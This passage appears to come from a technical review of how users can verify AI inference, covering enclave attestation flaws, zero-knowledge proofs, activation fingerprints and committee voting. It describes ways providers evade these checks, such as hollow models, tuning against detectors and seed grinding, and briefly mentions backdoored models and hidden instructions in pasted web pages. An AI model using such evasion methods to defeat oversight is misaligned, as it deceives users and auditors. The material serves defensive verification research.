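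The best-documented case is Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in enclaves. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry from the public catalogue of software flaws, reports that an attacker with the enclave's short-lived TLS key can relay or divert the session in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as complex and dependent on local access. It lists measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping firmware current, but no complete workaround.

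A post from the vendor, Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, also names Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium (CCC), an industry group. Sardar and colleagues record these responses as of September 2026:

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | One advisory in March, two more in August for related flaws |
| CCC prototype | Declared vulnerable in July, then archived |
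| Draft standard | Withdrawn by its authors in July |
| Edgeless Contrast | Advisory on relay attacks in July; still vulnerable in the researchers' analysis |
| Privasys | Seven advisories in September; two libraries moved to a different method |
| Meta | No advisory listed; still vulnerable in the researchers' analysis |

Meta had already fixed a related problem. Trail of Bits found that its attestation reports contained nothing to show they were recent, so an attacker who had once broken into an enclave could save its report and keys and impersonate it indefinitely. Meta responded by adding a random number from the client's side of the TLS handshake. This stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but the attacker can still pass the new number to a genuine enclave and get a new report. Sardar and colleagues say that Meta's updated specification combines a random number with the server's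 public key, a method that is also among the seven that failed.

#### How serious a leaked key is

News reports such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* raised doubts about the whole technology. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from a company that sells enclave software, replies that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right, but the patient depends on the combined system, and the sceptics argue that a system can be vulnerable where its parts connect even if each part is sound.

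*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) defends binding the evidence to the server's public key. It argues that an attacker who only relays encrypted traffic learns nothing, because the keys and the plaintext stay inside the enclave. Sardar and colleagues could accept this and still object, because their attack on that method starts from a leaked key. The disagreement is therefore about whether a designer should plan for such a leak.

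The theft of a single key from an enclave should expose as little as possible, even if an attacker capable of it has arguably already won. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats the damage as depending partly on how widely the stolen material remains usable. If a key serves a thousand sessions instead of one, the thief may be able to read them all from his own machine. The full audit, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), includes theft of the TLS key among its threat scenarios, which suggests that at least these auditors considered it a realistic concern.

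The usual fix is to attest after the handshake, with evidence that covers a value derived from the connection's shared secret. An attacker in the middle has a separate connection to each side, with different secrets, so the evidence shouldn't match. This requires an extra exchange before the client can send the prompt, and new software on both client and server. *TEE Anchor* instead proposes proving that the machine belongs to an organisation that keeps attackers away from its hardware. This also addresses diversion, but the patient must now trust that organisation, and she may have wanted an enclave because she didn't trust whoever ran the machine.

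### Sealed prompts and outside challengers

Optimistic checks need outsiders who can re-run a prompt, but enclaves are meant to stop outsiders from reading it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* combines the two, so its outside checkers, called fishermen, see only encrypted prompts and can't re-run them.

If a system disclosed the prompt whenever somebody opened a dispute, anyone willing to lose the challenger's bond could read it. With a $50 bond, a stranger could get a patient's medical history for $50, even if the answer was correct. Letting only the patient disclose her prompt prevents this, but then she has to suspect that something is wrong, and the answer's text may not show it.

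EigenAI's committee re-runs disputed prompts inside other enclaves, which hides the prompts from the machines' operators, but each of those enclaves needs the key to the prompt. If a committee has seven enclaves and each leaks 1% of the prompts it receives, a disputed prompt has a 6.8% chance of leaking. If one prompt in 100 goes to the committee, the average chance of a leak rises by only about 0.07 percentage points, but an attacker who can open disputes can choose which prompts to expose to the higher risk.

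A zero-knowledge proof made inside the original enclave doesn't reveal the prompt to anyone else, but *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* estimates that it takes at least 20 minutes and costs about $45. A much cheaper option is for auditors to send realistic invented prompts, which they can re-run without exposing anybody. This should catch a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but it wouldn't catch one that falsifies a single patient's answer.

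Publishing a hash of the prompt can also reveal the prompt. If the prompt is a form with ten million possible combinations of answers, a computer can hash them all within seconds and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this with almost no extra computation, but any later challenger then needs that number too.

### Answers used before the check ends

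A delayed check comes too late for a user who has already acted on the answer. An AI agent that makes one call a second could build another 1,200 steps on a false answer in the 20 minutes that a proof takes.

An agent can avoid acting on unproven output by waiting for each proof before it takes the next step, but if each of 20 steps needs a 20-minute proof, a task that took 20 seconds takes six hours and 40 minutes. It's usually better to make the agent wait only before actions it can't undo, such as a payment. If the provider generates all 20 proofs in parallel, the wait is about 20 minutes, and the proofs cost $900 at $45 each. The designer also has to list the irreversible actions correctly. The list should include sending an email, because the agent can't undo it once the recipient has read it.

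Waiting helps an agent only if somebody will check that particular answer. With random spot checks on 1% of answers, an agent that waits gains nothing for the other 99%. In an optimistic system, it gains only if a challenger is watching. A shorter challenge period reduces the delay but makes the check easier to defeat, because an attacker has to keep challengers offline for, say, one hour instead of five days.

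The patient may be unable to wait even 20 minutes for advice about a dose. Her software can at least mark the answer as provisional, so that the promise of a later check doesn't make it look more reliable than it is. This requires no extra computation, but it works only if she reads the warning and knows what to do about it.

### The weakest available option

Many services include a fallback so that a failed component doesn't stop everything. Suppose a service normally requires both an enclave's signature and a proof, but accepts the signature alone when the proof system is overloaded. At the invented prices used above, defeating both costs a forger $240,000. If he can overload the proof system for $1,000, he only has to defeat the enclave, which costs another $40,000.

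Average figures can hide this weakness. The service may use its fallback for only 1% of requests in an ordinary month, so 99% of answers have both protections. But the forger needs only one false answer, and he can cause the overload whenever he wants.

Rules that match the checks to the value of a task have the same problem. If a $1,000 trade requires a proof and a $10 trade doesn't, an attacker has a reason to split the $1,000 trade into 100 small ones. The service can prevent this by adding up related requests before it picks a check, but tracking which requests belong together gives somebody a more detailed record of what its users do.

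Trail of Bits found a similar flaw in WhatsApp's system. AMD regularly repairs the firmware behind its enclaves, and users' phones are supposed to reject machines running old, vulnerable versions. But the phones relied on the version number the firmware itself reported, so compromised old firmware could pass as a patched version. An attacker who controlled such a machine could have obtained users' data while their phones showed nothing wrong. Meta's phones now check the version against AMD's signed certificate and require a minimum version set in the app's code. As a result, they also reject uncompromised machines that haven't been updated yet.

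More generally, the user's software can hold a fixed list of acceptable combinations and refuse everything else. This removes the fallback, so the service goes down whenever the proof system does. As a compromise, the service can answer low-value questions with a visible warning during an outage and refuse the rest, if it can reliably tell them apart. A user who chooses from a menu like Nesa's still has to know which option her task needs.

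### Enclaves in encrypted messaging

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has applied this scepticism to WhatsApp and similar services. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from the mathematical guarantee, which end-to-end encryption helps to provide, that the company running the service can't read the messages. They worry less about AI that runs entirely on the user's phone, but some features need more computing power than a phone has, and they question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve that problem. In its broader campaign on AI, EFF argues that AI features must not reduce the security of encrypted conversations and that users need an accessible way to turn AI access off.

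Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* reports researchers' finding that enclaves are not enough for the strict guarantees of end-to-end encryption. dkg's *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a summary of an article for the ACLU (an American civil-liberties group), says confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. This worry is fair because Meta both runs the servers and writes the app that checks them.

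Meta made its case more than a year before the EFF article. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that use of the AI features must be optional, that the company must be open about when it uses Private Processing, and that people must be able to exclude their most sensitive chats. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* says the aim is to provide summaries and other help without giving Meta or WhatsApp access to the messages. These commitments go a long way towards meeting EFF's demands for consent and control, but privacy still depends on trust in chips and code rather than on a mathematical guarantee. Trail of Bits takes a middle position, concluding that enclaves can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details.

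Whether an enclave improves privacy depends on what it replaces. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) examines Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for conversations with Meta's chatbot. The provider can read ordinary chatbot conversations, so a working enclave removes that access. But an encrypted chat between two friends is already readable only on their two devices. If one of them asks for a summary, the enclave becomes a third place where the messages are readable. If each place has a 1% chance of a leak, the total chance rises from about 2% to about 3%.

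dkg would therefore run any AI in private chats on the user's own computers. This adds no outside reader, but it limits the user to models that those computers can run.

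## What a valid proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on an honest majority or on trust in a chip maker, so it is usually the strongest layer in a combined system. If the patient's software checks a proof and finds it valid, she can be almost certain of one statement about her answer, but that statement is narrower than most buyers would expect.

### What the proof certifies

A typical proof certifies that

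there exist weights *W* such that Com(*W*) = *c* and *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*) = *y*.

Here *c* is the published commitment, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *s* is the random seed that determines the choice of words. *F* is the computation the public architecture performs with a given set of weights. In practice, "there exist" refers to the one set of weights the provider fixed when it published *c*.

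A valid proof rules out many kinds of cheating, such as serving a good model to reviewers and a worse one to the patient under the same commitment, or switching models when the provider's servers are busy. If an auditor tested the model behind *c* last month, the patient gets that same model. But the proof doesn't show where the weights came from, whether they are any good, or how much computation the provider did.

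Buyers tend to think a valid proof guarantees more than it does. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents proofs as a solution to providers secretly deploying smaller models to save money. *Hollow-LLM Attack*, by Gong, Liu and Li, quotes a glossary from the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, which says that such a proof includes the model's size and confirms that "a certain computation has been done".

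| What a buyer may hear | What the proof shows |
|---|---|
| The advertised model wrote this | The committed weights give this answer |
| A large model did the work | The public architecture is large |
| The original model gives this answer | An integer version of it does |
| This is the model's typical answer | It is the answer for this seed |
| The advice is good | Nothing |

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to integers. On a standard set of texts, the integer version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 points after conversion on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the integer versions are still useful. But a provider can't serve the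 original and prove the integer version afterwards, because their replies would often differ. If each token independently had an 86.3% chance of matching, a 20-token reply would match in full only about 5% of the time.

Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by checking randomly sampled parts of the floating-point computation, within a tolerance for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could get almost half of the computation or almost half of the tokens wrong in every reply and still pass. Song argues that common ways to save money, such as substituting a smaller model, make more than half wrong. Lowering the detection threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

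If the provider can choose the seed in the fourth row, it has another way to manipulate the output. Suppose the honest model recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 tries. A provider that runs it with 3,000 different seeds has a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once, and can then give a valid proof of it. Sable, Solberg's system, prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies. Anthropic's FlashProve doesn't check sampling, according to Solberg, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if the model had ended it there.

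### Hollow models

Gong, Liu and Li show that a provider with private weights can also choose them, before publishing the commitment, so that a large declared architecture gives exactly the same answers as a small model the provider already has. The provider can then serve every request with the small model and produce a valid proof for the large architecture when somebody asks for one.

The attack works because a proof is about a result, and there may be more than one way to reach it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, while the formula 100 × 101 / 2 gives the same 5,050 in two steps. A proof that the sum is 5,050 is valid whichever method was used. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for an ordinary large model, so people treat a proof as evidence that the provider did the work. But a provider that designs the weights can build a shortcut into them.

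Gong and colleagues measured the savings on a small scale, with 64-token prompts on a desktop processor. They served a model with 6 layers and declared one with 12 layers that were twice as wide. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small model to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write the reply. The hollow model took no longer than the small one, so it saved 58% of the reading time and 68% of the writing time. Its proofs took about as long as the honest large model's.

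The share of its costs that a provider saves this way depends on how often it has to produce proofs. Suppose honest inference costs 1 unit per answer and a proof costs 41 times as much, which is Solberg's lowest figure for Sable. If every answer needs a proof, an honest provider spends 42 units per answer and a hollow one spends 41.32, a saving of 1.6%. If only one answer in 100 needs a proof, the honest provider spends 1.41 units per answer and the hollow one 0.73, a saving of 48%. The attack therefore saves the largest share under occasional audits, which are also the cheapest way to use proofs.

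Gong and colleagues stress that they haven't found a flaw in soundness, because every statement that the hollow provider proves is true. Their attack also applies only to private weights. Reviewers at a leading security conference accepted the paper but still doubted the provider's motive. Buyers often judge a model by its answers, so they may notice a large gap between the declared and the real size, and a small gap may save the provider little. This objection seems fair in the patient's case, since she cares about the quality of the advice, not the number of parameters. The attack matters more where a price, a quota or a regulation depends on the declared size.

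### Whether other layers would help

A consensus check won't catch a hollow model, because all the nodes run the same committed weights and get the same answer. Comparing the nodes' activations won't catch it either, for the same reason. Nodes that hold the weights could inspect them for signs of a shortcut, but a vote on outputs doesn't require them to.

An enclave will also attest a hollow model, so the buyer still pays a large model's price for a small model's answers. But the enclave can remove the provider's savings, because the provider has to pay for the whole computation if the attested program runs every declared layer and the client accepts answers only from that program.

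An audit program inside an enclave could do more by loading the weights, checking that they match *c*, running a set of agreed tests and signing the results. The patient's software would then accept proofs only for a commitment with a satisfactory audit. Since the audit happens once per commitment, it can be slow and thorough. Together, the proof and the audit would give evidence that her answer came from weights that passed the tests, which neither could do alone. The link between her answer and the committed weights would be mathematically proven, but confidence in the weights themselves would rest only on the hardware and the quality of the tests.

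The tests are the harder part. According to Gong and colleagues, checking that the weights aren't trivially empty wouldn't work, because a provider could design other shortcuts that pass the check. They expect behavioural tests to make cheating more difficult but not impossible. The audit might better measure what the buyer wants, such as the accuracy of medical answers, since a hollow model can't score higher than the small model inside it.

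A public reference model closes the gap more completely. Sable's commitment is a hash that anyone can recompute from an open model's published weights, using a fixed program to convert them to integers. The buyer can then be sure that *c* stands for the model she has read about. Companies that keep their weights secret can't offer this check.

### A bad model, run correctly

Suppose somebody who helped to train the model planted a backdoor that makes it recommend one company's drug whenever a prompt mentions a certain symptom. The provider doesn't know about the backdoor and runs the model as agreed. The proof is valid, the nodes agree and the enclave attests the right program, but a patient who mentions that symptom still gets the planted recommendation.

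The same happens if the training data contained false medical claims, or if the patient pastes in a web page with hidden instructions for the model. These instructions are part of *x*, and the proof shows that the model processed them correctly. Wang excludes poisoned data, adversarial inputs and the training process from NanoZK's threat model, and Gong and colleagues also leave out the origin of the weights. Song's design commits the provider to its hidden system prompt. This stops the provider from secretly changing the prompt for one user, but the prompt can still favour a sponsor's products.

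Proofs of training address part of this problem. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes one for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In its tests, proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as models grew about a hundredfold. Even a complete proof that a known procedure turned a committed dataset into these weights wouldn't show that the dataset was clean, though it would give investigators a fixed dataset to search.

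If a researcher finds a backdoor in a model a year after it was used, saved proofs of inference are still useful. Each proof is tied to a commitment that identifies the model, so anyone who kept the proofs can tell which answers came from the affected model, and the provider can't deny having served it.

### When a false statement passes

The proofs discussed so far have all been of true statements, but a proof system can also accept a proof of a false one, because of a weakness in the cryptography or, much more often, a bug in the program.

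The Fiat–Shamir transform, the usual way to make a proof non-interactive, is one possible weakness. The prover hashes its messages so far and uses the result in place of the checker's next random challenge. Security proofs usually treat the hash as a truly random function, but a real hash function is a short program, and the computation being proved may contain that program.

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov turned this into an attack on GKR, a standard protocol that checks a computation one layer at a time. For any hash function, they could build a computation that works out its own challenge in advance, which lets the prover prove a false result. They could also take any computation and build another that gives the same outputs on every input but makes it possible to prove a false one. Testing a program's outputs therefore can't show that it is safe to use with such a proof.

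In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to break real systems, because the computations involved are still highly contrived. This is probably true of inference too. Sable and zkGPT both use forms of GKR, and Solberg's soundness figure assumes an ideal hash, but an ordinary transformer doesn't compute its own challenges. The risk is greater when the provider also writes the circuit, the system of equations that defines the computation. It is less clear what a provider who controls only the weights could do. An independent review of the circuit would help. A patient who sends her own random challenges avoids the problem, but she then can't use the proof to convince anyone else.

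Developers using the same transform have also made the simpler mistake of leaving the statement out of the hash. The prover can then see the challenge first and pick a false statement to fit it.

Errors in circuits are much more common. *SoK* (2024), a survey of flaws in the compact proofs known as SNARKs, counts 95 circuit vulnerabilities that let false statements pass and four that block true ones. The most common kind is the under-constrained circuit, which lacks a constraint it needs. For example, an integer model often has to divide and round down. To prove that 13 divided by 4 gives 3, the prover supplies a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* with 13 = 4*q* + *r*. The circuit must also require *r* to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the developer forgets this requirement, the prover can claim *q* = 2 and *r* = 5, because the equation still holds.

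Large models can also overflow a proof system's counters. Sable counts modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so its counters return to zero after that many steps, but one run over 16,384 tokens looks up about 700 billion values in tables. If the system counted all the lookups together, a prover could repeat the same false lookup about 2.1 billion times and the count would be zero. Solberg avoids this by splitting the lookups into smaller groups. He also proves that each building block of the circuit allows exactly one output, which rules out errors like the one with the remainder as long as the code matches the design.

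The opposite error is an over-constrained circuit, which rejects a correct computation. *zkFuzz* (2025), which describes a tool that searches circuits for both kinds of error, warns that over-constrained circuits can deny service to honest provers. If a patient's software requires a valid proof, she gets no answer to the prompts that trigger the bug.

A second layer helps much more against these bugs than against a hollow or backdoored model, because an enclave or a committee can still reject a forgery that passes the proof check due to a missing equation.

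### How much traffic a provider can prove

Proofs of language models were barely practical a few years ago. ZKML, an early system, needed 67 minutes for GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In 2024, zkLLM made it possible to prove models about a hundred times larger in minutes. In a later test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

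Provers that use ordinary processors are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured one such prover, DeepProve, on only 16 tokens, and the proof for the largest GPT-2 it tested took almost nine minutes. NanoZK's longer times are projections. Wang measured complete transformer blocks up to a width of 128, then used these measurements and published GPU speeds to estimate about 14 minutes for the smallest GPT-2, whose blocks are six times as wide.

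Claims about very large models also rest on limited measurements. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Yunxiao Wang (2025) converted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, into a provable form but timed only some of its components. Proving one matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days, on a workstation's processor. About 95% of that time went on a reusable proof about the weights, so proving another multiplication with the same matrix should take about two and a half hours. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves time by proving only a sample of layers, and its result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama comes from a single run.

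The fastest systems are from 2026:

| System | Model and text | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 32 processor threads | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 32 processor threads | 526 seconds |
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | One GPU (projected) | About 14 minutes |
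| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |

Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token, so running it and proving its output take less computation. FlashProve's figure is for its default proof, which checks only the single token that follows a stretch of 1,024 tokens. Proving a 200-token reply this way, one token at a time, would take about half an hour of GPU time. An optional setting checks the whole reply at once, but by a looser standard. Sable proves every token, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes about 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

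Companies have begun to turn the idea into products. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. The company's early benchmarks come from a single H100, and it limits the text to 16,000 tokens.

Solberg puts the computation needed for a Sable proof at 41 to 50 times that needed to generate the same tokens without one. A provider that doubled its computing capacity and used the added capacity for proofs could therefore prove about 2% of its traffic. Song quotes a ratio between 71 and 93 for FlashProve, which would allow a little over 1%. That ratio compares proving time with the time taken to read a prompt. Writing a reply takes longer per token, so the share that could be proved may be somewhat higher for long replies.

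These numbers look better for a single important answer. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, about 700 times less than the $45 that *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* assumed. If the model's weights are public, the patient could reasonably wait a minute and a half and pay 6.4 cents before acting on advice about a dose. A service would need about 1,070 GPUs and $64,000 a day to prove a million such requests daily. Proving 1% of them would take about 11 GPUs and $640 a day, but for the other 99% users would have to rely on the other layers or on the deterrent effect of spot checks.

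## How well agreement between machines detects cheating

A provider may be able to prove only a percent or two of its traffic. For the rest, it needs a check that takes less compute. The obvious choice is to run the same prompt on another machine and compare the results, with some tolerance for differences between honest machines. How well this works depends on how large those differences are and on what an attacker can hide within the tolerance.

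### Why honest machines disagree

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

Besides the type of GPU, the order depends on the software, the number of GPUs sharing the model, and the batch, meaning the other users' prompts that the server is processing at that moment. One machine can therefore answer the same prompt differently at different times. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, the other prompts can even affect which parts a token reaches. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, always taking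 the most likely token, and got 80 different replies.

Random sampling causes much larger differences than rounding does. A model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so two honest machines with different random seeds will produce different replies even if they round identically.

Designers can remove both causes by sharing the seed and using software that fixes the order of additions. On identical hardware, this allows exact comparisons like those EigenAI's committee makes. A network of mixed GPUs needs a tolerance instead.

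### False alarms and missed detections

A test with a tolerance can reject an honest result (a false alarm) or accept a dishonest one (a missed detection). Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 batches of replies are dishonest, and the test catches all of them but also rejects 1% of the honest ones. It then raises about 20 alarms, and about half are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look, but not if it costs the provider its deposit.

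A checker can estimate the false-alarm rate from honest runs, because rounding errors don't change in response to the test. The rate of missed detections is harder to measure because it depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows the tolerance can look for changes that stay inside it.

### Comparing tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, needs only the reply and the random seed. Many inference programs choose a token by adding a random amount to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The checker runs the whole reply through its own copy of the model, uses the seed to add the same random amounts, and measures how far the provider's token falls short of the highest total.

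Suppose the model gives the token "5" a score of 10.0 and "50" a score of 9.2, and the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The totals are 10.3 and 10.1, so an honest machine should write "5". If the provider wrote "50", the test records a gap of 0.2. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

With a shared seed, the provider and checker choose the same token more than 98% of the time, so honest machines may differ on up to about four tokens in a 200-token reply. If the totals for "5" and "50" were 10.30 and 10.29, a provider could write either without looking suspicious.

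Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, using thresholds that allow at most 1% false alarms. On the two smaller models, the test needed 100 to 500 tokens to separate honest runs almost perfectly from runs with the wrong seed or with 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit key-value cache. The largest model, a mixture of experts, was harder to check. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, the average gap didn't reliably reveal that the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, was 1.1 instead of 1.0. When provider and checker used the same hardware and software, the average gap revealed the change within a few thousand tokens.

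The detection results also depend on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues tested one set-up that ran the correct model in different software, but left it out of the honest group for their main results. On the largest model, this set-up's gaps were as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so including it would have made an 8-bit cache much harder to detect.

Token-DiFR is better at judging a provider than at judging a single reply. If a provider uses 4-bit weights for only one reply in 20, the average gap rises by a twentieth as much as it would if every reply used them. The number of tokens needed to detect the cheating grows roughly with the square of that factor of 20, from 300 to about 120,000, or 600 replies of 200 tokens.

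A single false dose is even harder to detect. The test caps each gap to keep outliers from dominating the average. For detecting coarser weights, Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap that one in 1,000 honest tokens exceeds generally works well. With that cap, an honest batch of 5,000 tokens contains about five capped gaps, and a provider that changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds at most one more. The researchers recommend a much higher cap for rare errors, but the rarest errors they simulated affected 1% of tokens, or 50 in a batch of this size.

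They also tried an adaptive attack on a simpler test than Token-DiFR, which measures how unlikely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the checker's model. A provider with 4-bit weights can adjust its temperature until that average matches an honest provider's, which left the simpler test little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still caught this provider, but the attack was designed to fool the simpler test. An attacker who tuned the model against Token-DiFR might do better.

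The checker needs the model's weights, the provider's sampling code and the seed, so a customer can't use the method on a model with secret weights. With an open model, the customer can avoid needing the seed by requesting replies at temperature zero, where the model always outputs the most likely token. But a provider could then run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Comparing activations

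*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally. For every 32 tokens, the provider packs the 128 largest activations from the last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest because rounding affects them least. The checker re-runs the model on the prompt and the finished reply, then compares its activations with the fingerprint. It rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the finer digits of the rest differ too much.

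These tests gave a wide margin:

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

One of the hidden instructions was to advertise a vitamin supplement, and another, only three words long, was to praise tacos. The test also detected every provider that used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, as long as the checker used 32-bit numbers. Ong and colleagues report 100% detection and no false alarms.

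The researchers chose the thresholds after analysing those honest runs, so it isn't surprising that none of the runs failed. Even on fresh data, a perfect score wouldn't rule out occasional false alarms. For each pair of hardware set-ups, they tested 400 prompts on three models, or 1,200 replies. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.25%, 1,200 independent replies would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. A 0.25% rate would give a provider answering 10,000 prompts a day an average of 25 false alarms daily if every reply were checked.

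Ong and colleagues list several weaknesses. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small, so the test may distinguish the two reliably only on matching hardware. They didn't test compressed caches. Users might also search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, and so get an honest provider rejected.

The most serious weakness is that the fingerprint doesn't show how the provider wrote the reply. A provider can write it with a small model, run the large model once over the finished text, and send the large model's fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider still pays the costs it wanted to avoid, but they also say that reading a text is often three to five times as fast as writing it. If the small model costs a ninth as much as the large one, as in the prices *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* uses, the provider would save roughly 56% to 69%. The provider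 could also write "50 mg" by hand and produce a perfect fingerprint for it.

Karvonen and colleagues also have a fingerprint method, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations with a shared random projection. It detects 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens and sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It can't check how the provider chose its tokens either, so they recommend using it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

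### Checking entries from many layers

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that requires the checker to have the weights but not a GPU. The provider commits to the activations of every layer and publishes a 48-byte summary with its reply. The checker picks some layers, and some entries within them, only after the summary is published. The provider then reveals those entries and the inputs they came from. The checker recomputes each entry and accepts it if the difference is within a tolerance. For a 13-billion-parameter model, this adds about 1% to the provider's time and takes the checker 12 milliseconds.

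Baser and colleagues report that their method detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. The comparison includes attacks they designed to leave TOPLOC's fingerprint nearly unchanged, such as adding a little noise to earlier layers. On TOPLOC's own test prompts, both methods caught nearly everything. The 82.59% is consistent with Ong and colleagues' 100% because the attacks were different.

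The table with these figures also lists 0% detection for a method that stores the last layer's activations in full, although the paper elsewhere calls this method a high-accuracy upper bound. Ong and colleagues found that it missed nothing in their tests. The 0% may be a mistake, and the table gives no false-alarm rates, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

A separate test covers providers that want to save money:

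| Way of saving money | TOPLOC detects | TensorCommitments detects |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping layers | 97% | 99% |
| Simplified (low-rank) weights | 73% | 92% |
| 4-bit arithmetic sold as 16-bit | 62% | 90% |

Baser and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the checker picks layers. If the checker always picks the layers that matter most to the output, the attacker can tamper with the others and never be caught, though only about 4% of these attacks changed the output. If the checker picks at random, about 20% of attacks escape detection, and about 11% both escape and change the output. Mixing the two methods gives every layer some chance of being checked, provided the checker has the resources to check any one of them. Baser and colleagues say these results are evidence about one family of attacks and don't prove that the method is secure against every adaptive attacker.

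### Captured committees

A perfect comparison still fails if most of the machines doing the comparing are dishonest. Suppose 20% of the nodes in a large network collude, and the system draws committees at random. In a committee of three, the colluders have a majority if exactly two members collude (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.008), so the chance of a colluding majority is 10.4%. In a committee of seven, where a majority takes at least four members, the chance is 3.3%.

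Splitting the model makes capture more likely. If a system like Nesa's cuts a model into eight parts, each with its own committee of seven, an attacker needs to capture only one committee. The others will correctly process any false numbers they receive and agree on the result. If each committee has a 3.3% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − (1 − 0.033)⁸, or about 24%.

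| Committee size | One committee captured | At least one of eight captured | Nodes for eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 58% | 24 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 24% | 56 |
| 15 | 0.42% | 3.3% | 120 |
| 21 | 0.10% | 0.8% | 168 |

Larger committees detect cheating much more reliably, but they cost more and expose the prompt or its activations to more machines. Their reliability also depends heavily on the share of colluders. If a third of the network colludes, colluders hold a majority on a committee of seven 17% of the time.

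A stricter voting rule is another option. If a result needs five of seven votes, colluders can approve a false one only 0.47% of the time. But three colluders can then block an honest result, and 15% of committees have at least three. If all seven members must agree, colluders can approve a false result in only about one in 78,000 committee draws, but 79% of committees contain at least one colluder, who can block an honest result.

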